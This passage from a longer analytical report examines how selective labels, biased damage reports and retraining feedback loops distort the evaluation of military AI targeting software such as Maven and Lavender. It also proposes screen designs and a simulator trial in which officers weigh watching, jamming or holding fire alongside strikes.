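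*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6 per cent of defendants, and 15.2 per cent of those released missed a court date. Had all defendants been released, the rate would have been between about 11 per cent, if everyone jailed would have turned up, and about 38 per cent, if none of them would have.

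The problem is one-sided. Kleinberg and colleagues could work out what would have happened if judges had jailed more people, because a defendant in jail can't skip court, but not what would have happened if judges had released more. In targeting, by contrast, the harsher decision, to strike, is the one that reveals an outcome.

### A thousand nominations

Suppose software nominates 1,000 sites. Officers strike 600 of them, and analysts later record 570 of those as valid military targets. The developers report that the software is right 95 per cent of the time, but the other 400 nominations have no recorded outcome. The share of all nominations that were valid could be anywhere from 57 per cent, if all 400 were civilian, to 97 per cent, if all 400 were military.

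Another million nominations handled in the same way would not narrow that range. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an extreme example in which researchers see outcomes for only a quarter of cases, split evenly between two answers. A program that always gives one answer looks as accurate as one that always gives the other, although either could be much better across all the cases.

The true figure for the 1,000 sites is probably below 95 per cent, since officers are less likely to strike sites they doubt. It may not be far below, because they may also leave a real rocket store alone when a school next door is open or no aircraft is available.

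The record's second gap is that it doesn't show what waiting or capture would have achieved at any of the 1,000 sites, including the 600 that officers struck. With the payoffs used earlier, watching first would have been better if it let fewer than about 53 per cent of the military targets escape, but the strikes don't show how many would have escaped. Software trained on this record might learn to rank a strike on A above a strike on B, but not whether striking A is better than watching it. A developer could add "watch A" to the list, but would have to get its value from another source.

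### What a damage report records

The count of 570 military targets may also be wrong. An analyst comparing satellite pictures can see that a building has collapsed, but often can't see whether it held rockets or a family. If a tenth of the 570 were civilian, the possible share of military targets among all nominations would fall to between 51 and 91 per cent.

Albon (2023) reported that the US agency then running much of Project Maven was training its models to recognise destroyed equipment, using scenarios from the war in Ukraine. This could prevent a second strike on a burnt-out launcher, but it would not help an analyst decide whether the first strike had hit a launcher or a tractor shed. A measure that counted only physical destruction would class the missile strike on the school in Minab as a success.

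A strike on a site correctly recorded as military may still have been a bad decision. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) objects to scoring decisions by their results, because results depend partly on luck. An officer who bombs a building on a hunch may hit a rocket store. Another may destroy a rocket store that friendly troops would have captured the next morning. Software that learned only from outcomes would treat both strikes as examples to follow.

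Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because a bail decision legally depends on little more than a prediction. They warn against treating sentencing the same way, because a sentence also depends on deterrence, retribution and remorse, which their data don't measure. Targeting is more like sentencing, since an officer has to weigh more than whether a site is military.

### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

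Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being stricter than others. Suppose two officers each receive 100 similar nominations. The lenient one strikes 80 sites, 8 of them by mistake, and the strict one strikes 60, with 5 mistakes. Researchers use the software to drop the 20 lowest-scoring sites from the lenient officer's 80. If only 3 mistakes remain among the other 60, the software's selection is better than the strict officer's. This comparison uses only outcomes that analysts recorded.

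Kleinberg and colleagues made a similar comparison in New York. Stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and reduced missed court dates by 18.7 per cent. Jailing people in order of the algorithm's predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an increase in jailing of only 6.3 points.

The comparison is fair only if both reviewers receive similar cases. In New York, which judge heard a case depended largely on who was working that day. In a war, officers cover different areas, and the most experienced may get the hardest sites. A headquarters could assign nominations at random among qualified reviewers without changing anyone's standard for approving a strike, but it would be wrong to recruit lenient reviewers to get more data. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction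 a heuristic and gives a more formal method that also relies on differences between decision-makers.

Even a perfect comparison of this kind would only show which sites to drop from a list of strikes. It would give no outcomes for sites that every reviewer spared, and it would not show whether surveillance or capture would have worked better than a strike.

### Ranges and models

Another remedy is to report the whole range instead of the single figure of 95 per cent. This assumes only that the labels are accurate, and an army could do it today if it kept a list of the nominations it didn't strike. A range from 57 to 97 per cent doesn't overstate what is known, but it is too wide to be much use.

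Mansouri narrows such ranges by assuming a limit on how much the hidden cases differ from the observed ones. The odds that a struck site is military are 19 to 1. If the odds for otherwise similar held sites differ from that by at most a factor of two, they lie between 9.5 to 1 and 38 to 1.

| Assumption about the 400 held sites | Military share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 57–97% |
| Odds differ by a factor of at most 10 | 83–97% |
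| Odds differ by a factor of at most 2 | 93–96% |
| Held sites are just like struck ones | 95% |

The limit has to come from outside the strike record, and stricter limits look optimistic here. If 70 per cent of the held sites were military, the factor would be about eight. An army that chose a factor of two would be assuming that its officers were poor at spotting doubtful sites.

Researchers can also try to model how people made the decisions. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) estimates the decision and the outcome together. A simpler approach fills in each missing outcome from similar cases where the outcome is known. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), exact answers require that the decision be unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same recorded facts, and that every kind of case had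 a real chance of being observed.

Targeting is likely to break both conditions. An officer may spare a site after a colleague mentions seeing washing on the line, and nobody types that into the system. Forces may also never strike some kinds of site, such as buildings beside hospitals, so there are no similar strikes from which to fill in the gaps.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) treats the second condition as unrealistic and uses agreement among experts instead. If reviewers consistently reject a certain kind of case, researchers assume its outcome would have been bad. The equivalent in targeting would be to label a site civilian if every officer would spare it. But officers might all spare a real rocket store because it is next to a school, and the software would then learn that such rocket stores are civilian. To avoid this error, the method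 would need the reason for each hold, which a screen could log.

Unrecorded knowledge may matter less than one would expect. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict what judges would usually decide, and its predictions led to better results than the judges' actual decisions. What the judges noticed beyond the files seems to have misled them more often than it helped. Nobody has published a similar test on targeting officers.

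### Held sites as data

When a mistake costs only money, an organisation can gather missing labels by experiment. A lender could approve a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, and see who repays. The military equivalent, bombing some of the sites that officers had decided to spare, would be unlawful and indefensible.

Targeting has an advantage over bail, though. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but whether site A is military doesn't depend on anyone bombing it, and an analyst who keeps watching may find out. A record of sites that officers held off striking and then watched can therefore supply some of the missing labels.

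Suppose the army picks 100 of the 400 held sites at random and watches them for longer. It finds that 60 are military and 20 are civilian, and it can't classify the other 20. Leaving aside sampling error, between 60 and 80 per cent of held sites are then military, as are between 81 and 89 per cent of all 1,000 nominations. That range is much narrower than 57 to 97 per cent, and it doesn't depend on a guess about how well officers spot doubtful sites.

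If drones are scarce, the army can learn more by choosing carefully which sites to watch. Mansouri ranks hidden cases by how uncertain the outcome is and how much it matters, divided by the cost of finding out. In a test on loans with known outcomes, Mansouri hid some of the outcomes and then revealed about 16 per cent of those. Using the rule to choose which to reveal removed a median of 61 per cent of the uncertainty about large losses, compared with 16 per cent for a random choice. An analyst following the rule would watch a doubtful block of flats before an equally doubtful shed. The army would still need a random sample for a simple estimate of the overall rate, because the most doubtful sites don't represent the rest.

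Held sites can also provide evidence about waiting that no number of strikes could:

| | Site struck at once | Site dropped from the list | Site watched for six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was it military? | Sometimes clear from the wreckage | Unknown | Often clear |
| Would the target have escaped within six hours? | Unknown | Unknown | Known, if the drone stays |
| What would an immediate strike have done? | Partly known | Unknown | Unknown |

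These records also have a selection problem. Officers are more willing to wait when a target seems unlikely to leave, so the escape rate at held sites is probably lower than it would have been at the struck sites if officers had waited there. Assigning spare drones to held sites at random would not remove that bias, but it would give a fair estimate of what extra observation achieves at sites where officers are already prepared to wait.

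Some held sites will stay ambiguous. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses a similar problem in predicting patients' neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can leave the relevant outcome unknown. It scores predictions in the usual way where the outcome is certain and uses experts' best guesses elsewhere. An army could ask analysts who had not seen the targeting software's score to judge the ambiguous sites, and report those results separately. These judgments would help only if the analysts didn't share the software's mistakes.

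Observations are useful only if they reach the record that people consult. Nobody had updated the target's record with what analysts had noticed at the Minab school, so developers could hardly have trained software on it. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the military's systems did not communicate with each other.

### From strikes to new nominations

The gaps can grow if developers retrain the software on the results of strikes on sites it nominated. The software lists sites, officers strike some of them, analysts record the results, and developers add those results to the training data. The results from one list then influence the next.

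Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that one round of such retraining can move a model as far from the right one as the permitted settings allow. To adapt their example, suppose 900 rocket crews use farms and 100 use garages, and the software favours garages. If officers strike only the garages, every strike hits a crew, and retraining increases the software's confidence that garages are the sign of a crew. The software gets no evidence about the farms, where nine tenths of the crews are.

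In that example the labels are accurate, and the harm is that the software overlooks real targets. If officers struck a family's garage, an accurate record would count the strike as a mistake, and retraining could make the software more cautious, though only after people had died. If the record counts only destroyed buildings, the same strike is a success, and the next list may include more garages like it. Each round also adds data on strikes but none on watching a building instead.

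The enemy also adapts. Rocket crews that see garages explode will move to farms, so last month's results become a poor guide to this month's sites. Wood and colleagues say one attraction of AI-based decision support is that it can be retrained as conditions change. More frequent retraining would help the system learn the crews' new habits at sites the army still strikes or watches, but not at sites it ignores.

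Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the rejected cases in the training data and assuming the worst about their outcomes, within limits that the developers set. In simulated lending, this did almost as well as training with every outcome known. The method needs believable limits, and labels from held and watched sites could help an army set them. "The worst" here means whatever would make the model's predictions most wrong, which isn't necessarily what would do most harm to civilians.

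### Evidence from fielded systems

Public accounts of Maven, Gospel and Lavender do not show that any of them learns from strike outcomes in this way. Such training could be secret, but officials have described something different.

Two Israeli press accounts describe training that relies on analysts' judgements, and neither mentions strike results. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes the head of an intelligence unit's AI centre on a system that uses a list of people already incriminated to find "dangerous people". The unit updated the system about 150 times during the 2021 fighting in Gaza. In The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander*, the same officer mentions using intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm.

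Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that this system is Lavender or shares its technology, and that Gospel probably learns in a similar way. The method starts with a list of suspects and looks for people in the wider population who resemble them. If analysts add the people it finds to the list and developers train on the longer list, the method can produce a feedback loop without any strikes. The IDF (2024), Israel's military, says that its tools draw on intelligence that analysts have already assessed. Analysts can break the loop by checking each new name carefully, but if they take only the 20 seconds reported for Lavender, they may mostly feed the software's own guesses back to it.

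Strike reviews could supply better labels, but Sylvia (2025), in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, finds little sign that the Israeli military is trying to learn from its strikes. Sylvia, an analyst at the British defence institute RUSI, made this judgement without access to the systems.

Maven comes closer to having the parts of a feedback loop. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that users can check AI-generated image labels, order a strike and watch its effects in the same interface. ExecutiveGov reports that the director of the agency that took over Maven in 2023 credits its analysts with making the models more accurate. This describes people correcting labels rather than models learning from the results of strikes.

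*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a faster cycle, in which the system reviews damage reports after an attack and produces a new target list within minutes. This changes the list without necessarily changing the model, and it can still carry an error forward. If the damage report records only that a building collapsed, the site drops off the list and nobody has a reason to check who was inside.

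## Interface designs that show options other than a strike

A targeting screen could list watching, jamming or leaving a site alone as easily as it lists strikes, but officers may ignore those options if the screen is poorly designed. The closest tested precedent is a display the US Navy built in the 1990s for captains deciding whether to fire on approaching aircraft.

### The Navy's display for ships' captains

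In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking jet and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. According to *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996), the crew had three minutes and 40 seconds to decide, and five people at separate displays reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. A year earlier, the captain of the USS Stark had held fire on an aircraft that seemed harmless, and its missiles killed dozens of sailors. Both cases prompted the Navy's research programme on Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), so a display that only made captains slower to fire would not have solved the Navy's problem.

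One window of the TADMUS display showed planned responses to an aircraft, such as warning it, illuminating it with radar or jamming it. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that each response had a bar running from the earliest to the latest point at which it would work, and a moving pointer marked the aircraft's position. A captain could see whether there was still time for a milder step.

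Another window set out the evidence that the aircraft was a threat, the evidence that it wasn't, and what the captain would have to assume to accept either view. If calling it a threat meant assuming that it carried a weapon, for example, the captain could send a friendly aircraft to look. A similar window for site A might read "assumes that nobody lives here", which would give the officer a reason to send the drone.

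*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports a test of an early version of the system with eight expert teams, focusing on each team's captain and tactical action officer. Each team worked through four crowded peacekeeping scenarios in a simulator, with many aircraft and ships that were hard to identify. The teams had their usual displays in all four scenarios and the new display as well in two. The researchers varied the order to balance out the effects of practice.

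| What the researchers measured | Effect of adding the new display |
|---|---|
| Important aircraft and ships identified early and midway | More |
| Important aircraft and ships identified late | No clear difference |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | More |
| Warnings and radar illumination | No clear difference |
| Talk that passed on basic sensor data | Less |
| Attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft | No figures |

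The results show that a fuller display doesn't have to make experienced officers slow or passive. They don't show that it would prevent another Vincennes, although the officers rated the evidence window highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. The study lacked the resources to test each window separately, so nobody knows which ones helped. The researchers also compared the new display with an older one that presented much of its data as numbers, not with one that listed only attacks.

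The TADMUS researchers weren't trying to make captains compare options. An earlier analysis of 14 real incidents had found that officers compared them in only about 5 per cent of their 80 decisions about what to do. Twenty of the 80 were meant to end the incident and 14 to get more information, while the rest managed resources or improved the ship's position. This supports the view that trained officers think of intermediate steps without a menu, at least in situations they have practised.

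### Asking whether force is needed

Before listing any sites, the software could show the officer the objective, "stop rockets reaching the town", and have the officer estimate what would probably happen in the next six hours without a strike. Dhar and Nowlis suggested that people in a hurry choose between the options before deciding whether to take any of them. Asking this question before showing the list could reverse that order.

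Officers who answer the same question dozens of times a shift will probably stop reading it. Some also won't know enough to answer until they have looked at a particular site. In deliberate targeting, the commander may have answered the question weeks earlier. The screen could then show the commander's reasons and their date, and the officer would only have to indicate whether anything has changed.

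### Watching as a full row

When the officer selects site A, the screen could give every option the same amount of detail. The entries here are invented:

| Option | What it needs | Main risk | What the officer would learn | When to decide again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | Aircraft 10 minutes away | 1 in 20 chance that A is not military | Little about who was inside | After the strike |
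| Watch for six hours | Drone free until 6 p.m. | 10 to 40 per cent chance of escape | Whether a family lives there | Every hour, or at once if men load a launcher |
| Jam the radio | Another command's jammer, free in 20 minutes | The crew fires without orders | Whether the crew relies on the radio | After 30 minutes |
| Leave A alone | Nothing | The crew fires on the town | Nothing | When new reports arrive |

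The "watch" row takes its schedule and triggers from medical monitoring plans. Based on research on opportunity costs, the row would probably change some decisions, but not many. Listing one strike beside three alternatives could also push officers away from striking, much as listing extra painkillers seemed to push physicians away from choosing an opioid.

Armed forces may have little data on the chance of escape, but a rough range can be enough. With the payoffs used earlier, watching A is better whenever that chance is below about 53 per cent, so it is better across the whole range from 10 to 40 per cent. If the range were 10 to 70 per cent, the screen should show the officer that the estimate is too wide to determine which option is better.

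Software could work out that threshold only after someone had decided how much worse a mistaken strike is than a missed target. *Decision Support System Engineering for Time Critical Targeting*, by Pedersen, Van Zandt and colleagues, describes an older aid that matched aircraft to mobile missile launchers. Its algorithm similarly needed numerical values for targets and aircraft, which commanders did not normally state so exactly. A commander should set the figure for mistaken strikes, with legal advice, because a programmer has no authority to make that judgement.

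The row also needs current information about the drone. The data for the older aid often listed an aircraft's weapon only as "best available", which didn't help in calculating the weapon's effect. If nobody updates the drone's fuel or next mission, the screen may show six hours of watching as an option when the drone can't stay that long.

### Options that depend on other units

An interface could list capture, jamming and other nonlethal options only when a unit can carry them out. A later version of the Navy's TADMUS display had a similar feature. Its list of weapons changed automatically when one went out of service, and a captain could switch to another friendly unit's view to see whether that unit could help.

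If the software hides "detain the occupants" whenever no troops are nearby, the officer may never call the commander who could send some. The software could instead show one line under the main options, such as "Detain: nearest troops two hours away", with a contact. This would take little space and let the officer ask for troops.

### Innocent explanations beside the hostile one

For the men carrying long objects into site A, the screen could show separate probabilities for an armed group, farmers, aid workers and a family. Listing the innocent explanations separately should make officers less likely to underrate them. The screen could also show what would help confirm each explanation, such as drone footage of the men leaving for the fields at dawn if they are farmers.

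The choice of explanations could still bias the result, and the software may have too little data about civilians to fill in the evidence. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argues that armed forces have vast amounts of data about their enemies but know comparatively little about civilians. An officer might then take a blank space beside "farmers" as a sign that the men aren't farmers, when nobody has checked. The TADMUS evidence window listed missing information for this reason, and a targeting screen could do the same.

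### The officer's ideas first

Another design would give officers a minute to type what they might do about the rockets before the software listed anything. The software could then add its own options to theirs. This should make officers less likely to produce small variations on a machine's suggestions, as the students in the parking experiment did. A warning that important options are probably missing might also help, as a similar warning did with forgotten objectives.

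Spending a minute typing options is a long delay when a crew is loading a launcher, and an experienced officer's first idea is often good. Busy officers may also type "strike, watch" every time. It may work better if the operations staff write down options for each common kind of site before a shift, separately at first so that they don't copy one another. The software could then show the combined list when such a site appears.

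### Recording why officers hold fire

An officer who holds fire on a target could choose a reason from a short menu: it may be civilian, it is military but better left until later, another unit will deal with it, or no aircraft is available. Analysts and developers could then distinguish doubts about the target from practical obstacles.

If officers must give a reason only for holding fire, striking becomes the quicker choice. Before a strike, they should therefore also have to enter a reason for striking now. Officers may still pick whichever reason is least likely to get them into trouble, especially if commanders use the record to find people they consider too cautious. Analysts could check a random sample of the reasons against the video and messages.

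### What armed forces ask for

Existing policy proposals contain little about interface designs that show options other than a strike. Blanchard and Bruun, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), recognise that software which ranks targets influences what its users see, and that a design choice can create a risk even if nobody makes an error. But their recommendations are that governments consider separate international talks on decision support, learn from the debate on autonomous weapons, and commission research.

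Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, calls for decision-support software to undergo legal reviews as strict as those for weapons. The article, a guest post on the Red Cross's law blog and not an official position, also argues that military personnel working with machines under time pressure tend to prefer action to inaction. Such a review could examine which options a screen omits, but Viveros Álvarez doesn't specifically propose that.

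Armed forces may not be asking for such features either. Larry Lewis, the civilian-casualty analyst, told Newsweek that they rarely request tools to prevent civilian harm and so don't get them (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Exceptions include Palantir's check for schools and hospitals near a target. Lewis also stressed that someone has to check the results afterwards to tell whether a tool makes things better or worse.

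The strike on the school in Minab led US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report from September 2026. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Central Command also added more publicly available information and tightened its reviews of planned targets before commanders authorise strikes.

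These changes address the outdated record at Minab more directly than a "watch for six hours" row would. But Maven still can't correct the military's main intelligence databases, so an error there may reappear. The report also doesn't mention any change to the options listed beside a target. A flag would be more useful if the screen paired it with an action, such as "hold until an analyst compares this record with a recent image".

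That action needs an analyst with time to do it. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had already ended its wider civilian-protection programme in 2025.

### Clutter, delay and token options

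Showing four options for each of 20 sites would fill a screen with 80 rows. The software could show options only for the site the officer selects, and hide those that are clearly worse until the officer asks for them. For example, if a site has a 0.99 probability of being military and a 20 per cent chance of escape, striking it now is worth 8.9 and watching it 7.9 with the usual payoffs, so the "watch" row could be hidden. At site A, where watching is worth more than striking, the "watch" row should stay visible.

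Officers can remove useful information too, if the software lets them. Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, asked experienced naval officers about an early TADMUS design. One of the officers he classed as reluctant users preferred a screen without the window that showed rival explanations of an aircraft's intent. A commander who allows custom displays should decide which parts officers cannot remove.

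Extra questions also take time. At the rate of 80 targets an hour that one Maven user described, 15 more seconds per target would reduce the rate to 60 an hour. That may be too slow during an invasion, but some checks need not delay a strike. If the aircraft is ten minutes away, a drone can watch A in the meantime, and the software can prompt the officer to confirm the strike just before the aircraft releases the weapon.

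The length of the watch also has to suit the target. According to Pedersen and colleagues, a mobile missile launcher is typically exposed for less than 90 minutes, so an offer to watch one for six hours would be useless. When troops are already under fire, the screen should first list the fastest ways to help them.

Listing alternatives could make a strike look considered when nobody has considered anything else. Military planners already know this problem from throwaway courses of action, which are included only to make the preferred one look better. Software could make it worse, because a log showing that four options were on the screen might persuade an investigator that the officer had weighed all four. The log should instead record what the officer opened or requested. Commanders could also test whether the alternatives work, for example by pressing "watch" in an exercise and seeing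 whether a drone arrives.

Omission bias could also push some officers towards inaction, although Viveros Álvarez expects them to favour action. The TADMUS teams took more timely defensive action with the fuller display, which is mildly reassuring, but they were defending their own ships. A fixed time for the next decision would stop a temporary wait from becoming permanent by accident. A trial would have to measure whether officers wait too often.

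### A trial

Armed forces could test these designs on qualified targeting officers in a simulator. Researchers would randomly assign each officer to one of three displays: a list of strikes with a "reject" button, the same list with a bare "wait" button, or full rows for both strikes and alternatives. Every officer would have the same sites, scores, colleagues and radio links, and could request a drone whether or not the screen offered one. The trial would measure the effect of the display rather than the effect of extra equipment.

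Each officer might face 20 scenarios. Striking at once would be right in ten of them, for example because a crew is about to fire, and wrong in the rest, either because the site is civilian or because the target will still be there after the neighbours leave. Lawyers and experienced commanders would decide the right answers beforehand, without knowing which officers would see which display.

Researchers should score both kinds of error, since a display that merely made officers reluctant to strike would reduce mistaken strikes but increase missed targets. Here are some invented results:

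| Display | Mistaken strikes per 100 scenarios where striking is wrong | Missed targets per 100 scenarios where striking is right |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes and "reject" | 30 | 10 |
| Strikes and a bare "wait" | 20 | 20 |
| Full rows | 20 | 12 |

The bare "wait" button and the full rows prevent the same number of mistaken strikes, but the button causes many more missed targets. How much that matters depends on how common civilian sites are. Among 100 real sites like A, about 95 are military and 5 civilian. If all the mistaken strikes are on civilian sites, either new display prevents half a mistaken strike per 100 sites, worth 50 with the payoffs used earlier. The bare button misses 9.5 more military targets, worth 95, for a net loss of 45. The full rows miss 1.9 more, worth 19, for a net gain of 31.

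The trial would need about 55 officers for each display to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in mistaken strikes from 30 to 20 per cent, assuming that an officer's answers to different scenarios are only weakly related. Detecting a fall of six points, at the low end of the range in the Swedish study of public health spending, would take about 160 officers for each display. Showing that missed targets had not increased could take more.

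Logging what officers ask for would help researchers tell whether the display changed what officers considered or only what they chose. Researchers should then repeat the test after several weeks of regular use, because officers who read every row on the first day may later click past most of them.
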